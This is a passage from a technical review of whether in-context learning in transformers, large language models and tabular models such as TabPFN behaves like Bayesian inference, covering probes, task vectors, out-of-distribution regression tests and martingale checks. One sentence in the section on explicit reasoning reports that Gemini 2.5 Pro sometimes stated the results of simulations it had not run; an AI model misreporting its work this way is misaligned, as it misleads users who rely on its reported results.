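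Checking for such small drifts means examining many possible histories. The conditions also concern infinite continuations, but every trained network has a maximum length. Aswadi and colleagues cite tests on a larger model for tabular data that were inconclusive because they needed so many samples. A test of one of the weaker conditions on a small coin-toss transformer was more encouraging. For Markov chains, Aswadi and colleagues know of no condition weaker than Markov exchangeability combined with returning to every state infinitely often. They did not check any of these conditions for their own networks.

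A match with a known posterior is still informative even if nobody has checked the conditions, because it shows that the method recovered the right distribution. The unchecked conditions become a problem when the samples match no known posterior, as in the regression case. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that applies the method to the exact Bayesian forecasts, where any departure from the known prior must be sampling error. This control can't show whether a trained transformer's forecasts satisfy the conditions.

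Even a perfect match is evidence only about the model's predictions. The coin rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$ would pass all these tests without representing a posterior, so finding out whether a network represents one requires looking at its hidden states.

### What probes can show

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's hidden states while the network's weights stay fixed. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on a transformer that solved four-weight regressions. The probes' targets were $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights, with a separate probe for each layer and number of examples.

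The probes recovered $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. They failed on the input layer, so the network must have done some of the computation. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, which suggests that the network encodes both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the constructions in the same paper.

A flexible probe could do part of the calculation itself, since the prompt contains everything needed to work out the weights. To control for this, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on tasks that all had the same weight vector, so it never had to learn anything from its prompt. Probes on that network did considerably worse on the same kind of data, which makes it unlikely that the original probes did the whole calculation themselves. The researchers still describe the evidence as preliminary.

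Decoding a quantity shows that the hidden states contain information about it, but not that the network uses that information. A network could compute its forecast from one part of the hidden state and leave an unused copy of the weights in another. A probe would find the copy, but changing it would not affect the forecast. Ruling this out requires changing the encoded quantity and measuring the effect on the output.

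Even perfect decoding of both probe targets would not show whether the network represents its uncertainty. The least-squares weights give only the posterior mean, and the posterior covariance depends on $X^\top X$, which the probes did not target.

### Task vectors as posterior weights

Yan and colleagues combined decoding with intervention. They trained transformers on three fixed tasks at a time, using six-sided dice with unknown biases, regressions with six weights, or Markov chains with six states. The *task vector* $\theta_k$ of task $k$ is the network's average hidden state late in sequences from that task, minus the average over all three tasks. They then approximated the hidden state at position $t$ as

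$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu_{x_t} ,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at that position and $\nu_{x_t}$ depends on the current token. The coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are nonnegative and sum to one.

The three task vectors form a triangle centred on zero. Equal coefficients put the hidden state at the centre, and certainty about one task puts it at a corner. If the coefficients are posterior probabilities, the state should move from the centre to the correct task's corner as evidence accumulates.

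The coefficients closely followed the exact posterior in all three families. In a middle layer of the Markov chain network, they explained 98% of the variation in the posterior probabilities, and the largest coefficient matched the most probable task in 100% of cases. These figures fell to 16% and 72% when random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors. The approximation was worse in the last layers, where information about the next token dominates the hidden state.

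To test whether the network uses the coefficients, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If it does, its forecast should become the corresponding mixture of the three tasks' forecasts. The intervention reduced the KL divergence between the network's forecast and this mixture from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice.

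In control experiments on the Markov chain network, steering towards only the most probable task gave a divergence of 0.09, so the network does better with a mixture than with a single task. Swapping two task vectors gave 0.14 and assigning all three to the wrong tasks gave 0.20, although both changes stay in the same plane. The same task vectors also have to produce the right forecast after each of the six states, which suggests that the coefficients represent task probabilities and not just the next forecast.

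The regression evidence is weaker. The intervention reduced the typical error from 2.8 to 1.1, which is still more than twice the noise standard deviation. In all three families, the researchers set the coefficients directly, which tests how the network turns posterior weights into a forecast but not how it updates those weights when new evidence arrives.

### What happens with many tasks?

Three coefficients can describe a posterior over three tasks, but not a posterior over all possible chains. Yan and colleagues therefore trained networks on a mixture in which 90% of the sequences came from three main tasks and 10% from up to 1,024 minor tasks. With many minor tasks, the networks also predicted well on new tasks, and the hidden states for the new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the plane of the main task vectors.

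A theorem in the paper gives a reason why the hidden states leave the plane. Each row of a six-state chain has five free probabilities, but the plane has only two dimensions, so hidden states confined to it could not give accurate forecasts for every row unless tiny changes in the state caused large changes in the forecast. The theorem does not explain why the hidden states end up nearly perpendicular to the plane.

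Yan and colleagues used optimization on data from minor tasks to find a second subspace, perpendicular to the plane, that mattered for predictions on those tasks. They then suppressed each subspace in the middle layers. The table gives the increase in loss as a percentage of the improvement the network normally gets from the prompt.

| Task family | Plane suppressed: main tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Second subspace suppressed: main tasks | Second subspace suppressed: new tasks |
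|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The intervention subtracted more than the whole component in each subspace, which helps explain how the loss could rise by more than 100%. Suppressing random directions instead of the second subspace had almost no effect. One network can therefore use separate parts of its hidden state for familiar and new tasks.

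The second subspace encodes statistics of the prompt, such as token counts. So for new tasks, there is good evidence that the network uses something like a sufficient statistic, but not that it represents a distribution over tasks. This distinction is partly terminological, since a network that stores 5 heads and 27 tails has the same information as one that stores the parameters of Beta(6, 28).

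Accurate predictions also don't guarantee this kind of geometry. In another experiment, each task was a string of 20 balanced brackets scattered among random digits. The network reached a nearly optimal loss, but its hidden states depended on the entire sequence of brackets so far and did not reduce to a task vector plus recent tokens. The number of unclosed brackets left 58 to 84% of the hidden states' variance unexplained, while the full bracket sequence left about 3%.

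### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the kinds of evidence that a transformer holds a posterior, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average loss | Large errors on common prompts | Different forecasts on rare prompts |
| Equal predictions at every prompt length | A method that is accurate only on average | A different posterior with the same means |
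| Equal response to interventions on the data, such as permuted token labels | A match that holds only on training data | Another method that relies on the same structure |
| A coherent implied posterior | Forecasts that no single prior could produce | A counting rule with no explicit posterior |
| An internal representation with the right causal effect | Information that the network encodes but does not use | A different mechanism in other layers or on other tasks |

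The weaker kinds of evidence in this list are still needed alongside the stronger ones, because a network could use an internal posterior and still forecast badly, for example if its prior were wrong. The best case for a posterior would combine all five kinds in the same network. Aswadi and colleagues sampled implied posteriors without examining hidden states. Yan and colleagues did intervene on hidden states, but they did not sample implied posteriors.

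## What happens when prompts differ from the training distribution?

Transformers trained on linear regression often predict badly on prompts unlike their training data, even when least squares would solve the problem exactly. The Bayesian account predicts some of these failures, because the optimal predictor for the training tasks would fail too. It doesn't cover failures on prompts that training never produced, since those prompts had no influence on the network.

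### New tasks and new inputs

Suppose a model is trained on noiseless linear regression tasks with two weights, and the second weight is zero in every training task. The training prior then gives zero probability to any other value of that weight. If a test task has weights $(1, 1)$, a Bayesian predictor with this prior will ignore the second input, however many examples the prompt contains.

Now suppose the second weight varies but the second input is zero in every training prompt. The second weight never affects the outputs, so the training data would look the same whether that weight was always zero or came from a wide bell curve. A Bayesian's prediction for the input $(0, 1)$ depends on the second weight's distribution, which the training data doesn't determine.

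Least squares would still work under both changes, since it recovers any two weights from two examples that differ enough. If a network fails on new inputs, that is therefore evidence that it does not run least squares, but not evidence about whether training leads to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

### Training on half of the space

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) made both kinds of change in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. Their regressions had 20 weights, up to 40 examples and no noise. They randomly split the 20-dimensional space into two perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces. In one experiment, they drew the training weight vectors from only the first subspace and the inputs from the whole space. In the other, they drew the training inputs from only the first subspace and the weight vectors from the whole space.

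In both experiments, the 12-layer networks did well on new prompts from the training subspace and much worse on prompts from the perpendicular one. The error rose gradually as the researchers mixed in more of the perpendicular subspace. Least squares solved all of these problems once it had enough examples. Training the networks for up to three times as long made no noticeable difference.

The comparison also included ridge regression, gradient descent and a Bayesian method that averaged the predictions of weight vectors sampled from a posterior. The Bayesian method used a Gaussian prior over all 20 weights, so it was not the optimal predictor for the restricted weights on which one network was trained.

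### Restricted weights

Call the training subspace $A$ and the perpendicular one $B$, and split a test task's weights into $w_A + w_B$. If a predictor's estimate $\hat{w}$ always lies in $A$, Pythagoras gives

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{w} - w_A \rVert^2 + \lVert w_B \rVert^2 .$$

For a standard Gaussian query, this is the expected squared error of the prediction. On tasks drawn from the whole space, $\lVert w_B \rVert^2$ averages 10, so any predictor confined to the training subspace has an expected squared error of at least 10, even with unlimited examples.

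The Bayesian predictor with the restricted prior does slightly worse than that. Strictly speaking, it has no posterior after more than 10 noiseless examples of such a task, because no weight vector in $A$ fits them all. If it allows for a tiny amount of noise, its estimate becomes the least-squares fit within $A$, which treats the contribution of $w_B$ as noise. After $n$ examples, this adds $100/(n - 11)$ to the error on average. The table gives the expected errors after 40 examples.

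| Test tasks | Always predicting zero | Least squares | Bayesian with the restricted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training subspace | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular subspace | 10 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Whole space | 20 | 0 | 13.4 |

A network that had perfectly learned the optimal predictor would therefore fail these tests. The experiment refutes the idea that a transformer trained on any set of linear regressions will learn a general regression method. But earlier claims about least squares concerned networks trained on weights from the whole space, and this experiment does not bear on those claims.

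The networks' errors on the training tasks are more informative. When Hill and colleagues also restricted the weights to subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions, the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace. Minimum-norm least squares in the whole space would need 20 examples to reach zero error in every case. With a 10-dimensional subspace, its expected error after 10 examples would still be 5, while a predictor with the restricted prior would have zero error. The networks had evidently learned which weights were possible, as the Bayesian account implies.

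Changing the noise gave a similar result. When the researchers trained a network on noisy outputs and tested it on noiseless ones, its error was similar to that of ridge regression and higher than that of least squares. A Bayesian who still expected the training noise would also keep shrinking the weights.

### Restricted inputs

The experiment with restricted inputs is a fairer test of whether a network runs least squares, because minimum-norm least squares is the optimal predictor for that experiment's training prompts. The formula works equally well for inputs in any direction, but the network predicted less accurately for some directions than others, so it was not running least squares on all 20 input coordinates.

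The network does not appear to project the inputs onto the training subspace and run least squares on the result. Hill and colleagues calculated the errors this method would make on inputs that mixed the two subspaces, and the network's errors were different.

This result does not test the Bayesian account, because two Bayesians can agree on every training prompt and still differ on mixed inputs. One who is certain that all weights in the perpendicular subspace are zero would run least squares on the projected inputs (again allowing for a little noise), while one with a standard Gaussian prior for those weights would run ordinary least squares. The network matched neither, but nothing in its training favoured either one. The result does count against the stronger claim that the network computes a posterior over all 20 weights and can apply it to any input.

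Even on inputs from the training distribution, the network did not match least squares exactly. With fewer examples than weights, all the methods had similar errors. With more examples than weights, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the network's or ridge regression's. Only rounding limits the accuracy of least squares on noiseless data, so the absolute difference can be small even though the ratio is large. Like the limited precision that Liu and colleagues measured, this gap is evidence that the network does not implement an exact solver, but it has little effect on the training loss.

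### A warning sign in the hidden states

The last layer's hidden states also differed between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. For each prompt, Hill and colleagues collected the hidden-state vectors at the input positions and computed their main directions. On familiar prompts, two directions accounted for most of the vectors' length and were nearly the same across prompts. The researchers call this pattern a *spectral signature*. On unfamiliar prompts, the vectors were spread over more directions, which changed with the prompt.

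A statistical test based on the two directions classified 94% of prompts from the training subspace as familiar, but only 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a network trained on inputs from the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%. Prompts with a clearer signature also tended to have lower error.

The signature could help detect prompts on which a network is unreliable. It gives little information about how the network makes its predictions, since the last layer mainly has to pass on a single number, and many methods could produce the same pattern in that layer.

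### Larger inputs and larger outputs

Inputs can also differ from the training data in size. After training on long prompts, a single layer of linear attention multiplies the average of $y_i x_i$ by a stored matrix that corrects for the covariance of the training inputs. If every input in a test prompt is $c$ times as large, the outputs $y_i$ are too, so the average grows by a factor of $c^2$ while the matrix stays the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that the predictions are then $c^2$ times too large, so doubling the inputs makes them four times too large. Least squares avoids this error because it uses the prompt's own $X^\top X$. On long prompts, the layer still predicts well when the weight vector is new or when the query comes from a different distribution than the examples. It fails only when the distribution of the example inputs changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*.

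Deeper networks have the same weakness in a milder form. Hill and colleagues multiplied all inputs by factors between 0.5 and 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression hardly changed, but those of a transformer trained at one scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on inputs with equal variance in every coordinate. These networks still worked when each coordinate's variance came from an exponential distribution with mean 1, but failed when those variances were multiplied by four or nine.

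Their errors also rose sharply on prompts longer than those in training, probably because the architecture learns a separate vector for each position, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training prompt.

In the earlier test, Liu and colleagues made the regression weights ten times larger but did not change the inputs. The transformer's error grew far too much, while gradient descent remained accurate.

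This changes the task, but the Bayesian predictor would not fail. A Gaussian prior gives every weight vector a positive density, so the optimal predictor would recover the larger weights exactly from 20 noiseless examples. However, training would never include such a task, because the probability that five standard Gaussian weights are together that large is about $10^{-105}$. Like the very rare prompts discussed earlier, such tasks have no influence on what the network learns, so the result does not contradict the argument from the training loss.

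### Success on tasks outside the prior

Some networks do better on tasks outside the training distribution than a Bayesian with the training prior could. Goddard and colleagues trained networks on tasks whose weight vectors had length 1 in 10 dimensions and lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction $v$. The networks switched to a general solution once the training tasks covered enough of the task space, at an angle of about 120°, or about 135° with a noise variance of 0.25. At larger angles, the networks had low errors even on tasks pointing opposite to $v$.

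A Bayesian with the 120° prior would fail on the opposite tasks. Every training vector has a component of at least $-0.5$ along $v$, and so does the Bayesian's estimate, which is an average of them. The task $-v$ has a component of $-1$, so the expected squared error is at least 0.25 however long the prompt is. The network instead behaved as if its prior covered the whole sphere.

The 120° region contains 94% of the sphere, because in 10 dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. On the training tasks, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the whole sphere would therefore predict almost as well as one with the correct prior. Its expected log loss over a complete prompt would be at most $-\ln 0.94 \approx 0.06$ higher. For a 60° region, which contains only 6% of the sphere, the limit is 2.8. Networks trained on the 120° region could therefore reduce their loss very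 little by learning where it ended.

Networks can also fill in larger gaps in the training distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two training distributions for a single layer of linear attention. In the first, all weight vectors came from one $r$-dimensional subspace. On tasks from a subspace tilted by an angle $\theta$, the layer can recover only the part of the weights that lies in the training subspace, which leaves an error of $r \sin^2\theta$ even on very long prompts. In the second, half the weight vectors came from one subspace and half from a perpendicular one. They prove that long enough prompts then make the error as small as desired at every angle between the two subspaces, even though no training task came from between them.

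The architecture explains this result for the linear layer. The layer's best weights depend on the training tasks only through the average of $w w^\top$, which is the same for this mixture as for a Gaussian spread evenly over both subspaces. A transformer with the GPT-2 architecture could in principle distinguish the two distributions, but its error also fell almost to zero at every angle as prompts got longer. A Bayesian predictor with the mixture as its prior would do much worse. In two dimensions, that prior requires one of the two task weights to be zero, so on the task $(1, 1)$ the predictor would fit one weight and set the other to zero.

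Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning extends to new tasks that are combinations of training tasks, but this cannot fully explain how deeper networks behave. Combinations of the vectors within 15° of a fixed direction can produce any vector in the space, yet the networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on such a narrow region failed outside it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that their GPT-2 model struggled with mathematical functions unlike those in its training data. The model behaved as if it chose a type of function from training that gave low errors on the new task, then fitted a function of that type to the examples in the prompt. A Bayesian whose prior matched the training distribution would do roughly the same.

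### Does wider training restore the match?

Training on more varied inputs serves a different purpose from training on more varied tasks. On noiseless data with a Gaussian prior, least squares is the optimal predictor for any input distribution, so varied inputs only extend the range of prompts on which the network is trained to match it. A network that Hill and colleagues trained on inputs at scales 1, 2 and 3 had much lower errors at other scales than networks trained at one scale. The GPT-2 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on randomly drawn input variances also performed better on larger inputs, but they still did worse than least squares when the variances were nine times as large as in training.

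A single linear layer gains much less. With exponentially distributed variances $\lambda$ and very long prompts, its best multiplier for each coordinate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]} = \frac{2}{6} = \frac13 .$$

In a coordinate with variance $\lambda$, the layer's estimate is therefore $\lambda/3$ times the correct weight, so it is correct only when $\lambda = 3$. Unlike the GPT-2 networks, the layer fails even on its training distribution, because no single multiplier is correct for every prompt.

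Training on more varied tasks changes the optimal predictor itself. The best evidence that networks follow this change comes from Bai and colleagues and Panwar and colleagues, who trained networks on mixtures of noise levels and of regression classes. Both groups tested their networks on prompts from this wider training distribution. Outside it, the networks may extrapolate well, as on the sphere, or badly, as with very large weights, and the wider prior does not determine which.

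In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that transformers match or outperform classical methods under many non-Gaussian distributions of weights, inputs and noise. With exponentially distributed weights, for example, their network did better than least squares and ridge regression on prompts of up to about 30 examples. When the noise had infinite variance, the network improved with longer prompts, while those two methods did not.

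Cao and colleagues call this robustness to distribution shift. However, they trained and tested the networks for non-Gaussian inputs on the same distribution, and their other results also look like adaptation to the training distribution. Knowing little more than the prior's mean is enough to produce the advantage with exponential weights. Least squares and ridge regression start with every weight at 0. If each weight has mean 1 and variance 1, starting at 1 instead halves the expected squared error before the first example. None of the classical methods was Bayes-optimal for this prior, so the comparison does not show how close the network came to the optimal predictor.

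### Adjusting the attention temperature

Researchers can also correct for some changes without retraining. Demir and Doğan adjust the *attention temperature*, a number that divides the attention scores before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. They analyse a simplified attention layer, with weights set to imitate ridge regression at a temperature of 1. Suppose that the test inputs have $a$ times their training variance, the $d$ regression weights have $b$ times theirs, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If both variances were 1 in training, the best temperature for $n$ examples is approximately

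$$\tau = a + \frac1n \Big( \frac{\sigma^2}{b} + a d \Big) .$$

On long prompts this temperature is close to $a$, which corrects the error that Zhang and colleagues describe. Doubling the inputs gives $a = 4$ and makes the predictions four times too large. The layer's predictions are inversely proportional to its temperature, so a temperature of 4 corrects their size. On short prompts, the second term shrinks the predictions further. With no shift, $1/\tau$ is $n/(n + d + \sigma^2)$, almost the same as the best multiplier for a single layer of linear attention. In simulations with 50 weights, adjusting the temperature brought the layer's error close to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor for the new distribution.

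A single temperature can correct only an overall change of scale. If the variance quadrupled in one direction and stayed the same in the others, a temperature of 4 would correct predictions in that direction but make them four times too small in the others. The formula also requires someone to know or estimate how the test distribution differs from the training distribution, because the layer does not infer this from the prompt.

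## Does the account extend to large language models and tabular models?

The account extends much more easily to tabular models than to language models. The developers of tabular models such as TabPFN choose a prior and train on synthetic tables drawn from it, so the argument from the training loss applies directly. Language models are trained on text, for which nobody chose a prior or can write down the tasks or likelihoods.

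The loss decomposition still holds for text. Training on log loss pushes a language model's forecasts towards the true conditional distribution of its training text, but no formula gives that distribution. It may also differ from the distribution a user has in mind. Someone who types in a record of coin tosses may expect the model to treat them as independent, but strings of heads and tails on the internet include puzzles and sequences that people made up. A model that predicted such text perfectly would therefore not forecast by simply adding one to each count. Most chat models are also trained to follow requests, which is called *instruction tuning* and can move their forecasts away from the distribution of the original training text.

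### Text as a mixture of hidden Markov models

Xie and colleagues dealt with the missing prior by assuming one. In their theory, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, in which the tokens depend on hidden states that follow a Markov chain. The document's "concept" sets the transition probabilities between these states. For example, the concept might be a short biography, which usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation.

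A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" fits this concept within each example but not between examples, because biographies rarely jump from a nationality to another person's name. The prompt is therefore improbable under the training distribution, and standard theorems about posteriors do not cover it. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still identify the right concept, $\theta^*$, if every other concept $\theta$ satisfies

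$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}} .$$

The left side is the average evidence against $\theta$ from the $k$ tokens of one example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural jumps between examples. Suppose each token provides 0.3 nats of evidence and a jump can mislead by up to 2 nats. A ten-token example then provides 3 nats, which leaves at least 1 nat after subtracting the misleading evidence, so ten such examples reduce the odds of the wrong concept by a factor of about 22,000. A five-token example provides only 1.5 nats, so the condition fails. For concepts too similar to satisfy the condition, a second result gives a bound on the extra error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

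The theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution, and that the separator between examples is not much more likely under one concept than another. It covers only the most probable output in the limit of many examples, so the match is weaker than the one between small transformers and smoothed counts. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

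Xie and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 synthetic documents with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or random transitions, or when the prompts came from new concepts. A 12-layer transformer and a recurrent network had nearly the same loss on held-out documents (1.33 and 1.35), but on prompts with 64 examples the transformer's accuracy was 81% and the recurrent network's was 96%. A model's loss on ordinary documents is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on prompts that are improbable under the training distribution.

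### The martingale property

Some tests need no known prior. One checks the martingale property introduced earlier, which a Bayesian's forecasts satisfy when the order of the data is irrelevant. It applies to any number of steps ahead. After observations $z_{1:n}$, it requires

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

for every $k \ge 1$, where the right side averages over everything the model might generate in between. After seeing the results of 50 patients in a trial, for example, a model should give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery.

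Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, sampled continuations from Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, and compared the drift with the sampling error of an exact Bayesian model.

| Data in the prompt | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses | 25 | Mostly within sampling error, with GPT-4 the main exception |
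| 50 coin tosses | 100 | More frequent violations |
| 100 draws from a bell curve | 50 | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients described in words | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models reported |

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the spread of estimates from different continuations shrank at the Bayesian rate as the prompt got longer. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but was closer to the Bayesian rate for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses.

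The result is good evidence that these early models did not treat the data as exchangeable, but a Bayesian who expects order to matter would fail the test too. For example, the earlier forecaster always gives probability 2/3 to the last outcome repeating. After heads, it gives heads probability 2/3 on the next toss and 5/9 on the one after. These probabilities violate the martingale property, but they are exactly right for someone certain that the tosses follow that Markov chain. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that long continuations also make failure more likely. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100.

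In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average forecast drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, because drifts in opposite directions after different histories can cancel out.

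### Coin flips and explicit reasoning

Coin-flip experiments compare a language model with a Bayesian model whose prior is assumed by the experimenters. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that language models often started with biased priors but updated in a broadly Bayesian way. The flips in the prompt also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias.

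*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports larger errors. It showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared each forecast with $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 1. A strong prior in favour of fair coins could explain the first error. The second would require a prior that almost rules out moderate biases. The prompt, "Predict the next flip", is another possible explanation, because a model tuned to give the best single answer should always name the likelier side, whatever its exact probability. Showing all the flips in one prompt changed the forecasts, especially those of the smaller models.

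Newer models can do much better if they reason in writing before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026) gave models the prior and likelihoods for eight fictional classes of protein, then the results of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, the models' stated posteriors were soon far from the exact ones. With reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 were nearly exact when the posterior had a formula. When there was no formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had not run, but it came close to the right answer when it had a Python tool.

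These models applied Bayes' rule as explicit arithmetic to a prior stated in the prompt. This differs from the small experiments, where the prior is in the weights and the network forecasts without any intermediate text. The results without reasoning are closer to the small experiments, but the models still had to state a whole posterior rather than just predict the next observation.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

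Language models can give different answers when the same examples are reordered. In Xie and colleagues' synthetic experiment, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of this variation could be consistent with Bayes' rule, because the examples in a prompt are not independent under their training distribution. But when order carries no information, as with coin tosses, the optimal forecast is the same for every order.

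Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that such a model can still be close to Bayesian on average. Let $b$ be the optimal forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of these forecasts over orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q^g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J ,$$

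where $J \ge 0$ is the cost of using one order instead of averaging. Suppose the optimal forecast for heads is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.4 for the other. The average is exactly right, and each single order costs about 0.03 bits.

For prompts with 256 coin tosses, the error from using a single order was about 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. These errors are small, but raw frequencies are also nearly optimal on prompts this long, so short prompts are a better test. After four tosses, the averaged forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian forecast, which adds one half to each count, than to the raw frequencies. They were about equally close to the add-one rule, so the experiment shows smoothing without identifying a prior.

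Chlon and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of numbers from a noisy linear relationship. With four pairs, its forecasts were closer to the Bayesian predictive distribution than to a fixed-width least-squares forecast in 95% of cases, so they reflected some uncertainty about the regression weights. They were still 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecasts, and the gap fell to 0.13 bits with 100 pairs.

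The effect of order on log loss depends on the task. On a set of exam questions, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.002. On questions with retrieved passages, averaging lowered log loss by 0.10 per token for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Much of the sensitivity to example order comes from position information. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example, the variance between orders in a Bayesian prediction task fell by a factor of 21, with a slightly higher loss. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, so a general-purpose model cannot simply ignore order.

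The decomposition holds for any predictor, Bayesian or not, so only the measured errors can support the "Bayesian in expectation" claim. Those errors are small for coins and larger for regression. Users usually get a forecast from one order of the data, not the average over orders.

### Tabular models

TabPFN takes a table of labelled rows as its prompt and predicts the label of a new row without updating its weights. It is a prior-data fitted network, a kind of model that Müller and colleagues introduced. For each training table, the developers draw a random mechanism, such as a causal model or a neural network with random weights, and generate rows from it. As *TabCUQ* (2026) explains, the optimal forecast of a held-out label is the posterior predictive under this prior over mechanisms, and the network approximates it without constructing a posterior. *TabMosaic* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026)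 extends the argument from predicting one label to jointly predicting any set of missing cells.

This construction does not guarantee that training succeeds or that the prior suits real tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty is closely tied to its synthetic prior. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. Even a perfect Bayesian is calibrated only on average over its prior, so it can be systematically wrong about a particular population. For example, after 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads 3% of the time, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would on average give heads a probability of 3.5%.

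Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested three tabular models on simulated patients whose true risks were known. TabPFN-3.5's average error was equivalent to that of a penalised logistic regression in 44 of 48 main scenarios and lower in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and an event rate of 3%. The standard for equivalence was loose, because in 12 scenarios even predictions using the true risks counted as only equivalent to the regression, not better. With 3,000 patients and event rates of 10% or 30%, the regression, TabPFN-3.5 and a model called Mitra-v2 met a stricter calibration standard in 63% to 83% of samples.

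The third model, TabICLv2, met it in only 8% to 39%. Its developers divide its output scores by 0.9 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the forecasts more extreme. With 3,000 patients, removing this step eliminated up to about half of the model's average error. A small adjustment after training can undo some of the calibration that training on log loss encourages.

Tests of TabPFN have found departures from the martingale property. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, used TabPFN to generate extra rows and estimated parameters from the completed tables, a form of predictive Monte Carlo. They cite an earlier finding that TabPFN violates the property, and they also observed departures from a weaker condition, though these looked subtle. The method therefore has no theoretical guarantee, but it is useful in practice because its intervals contained the true parameters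 about as often as they should. Still, a forecaster that violates the martingale property cannot match any single prior exactly, even if it ignores the order of the rows, as TabPFN does.

### Which findings carry over?

Some evidence about mechanisms carries over to large models. Chlon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states encode the number of heads in a sequence of coin tosses. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from one prompt to another, the second prompt's forecast moved 85% to 88% of the way to the first prompt's forecast. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

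| Finding from small tasks | Status in large language models |
|---|---|
| Forecasts close to smoothed counts | Shown for Qwen2.5 on some coin and category prompts, but other models and formats gave large errors |
| Regression forecasts close to the Bayesian ones | Partly shown for Qwen2.5, with large gaps on short prompts |
| Hidden counts that affect the forecast | Shown for coin tosses in Qwen2.5-7B |
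| Induction heads | Found in language models, but not shown to smooth counts optimally |
| A prior that matches the training tasks | Extrapolation, because nobody knows the distribution of tasks in text |
| Task-diversity threshold and transient generalization | Extrapolation, because nobody can list the training tasks or calculate the memorizing predictor |

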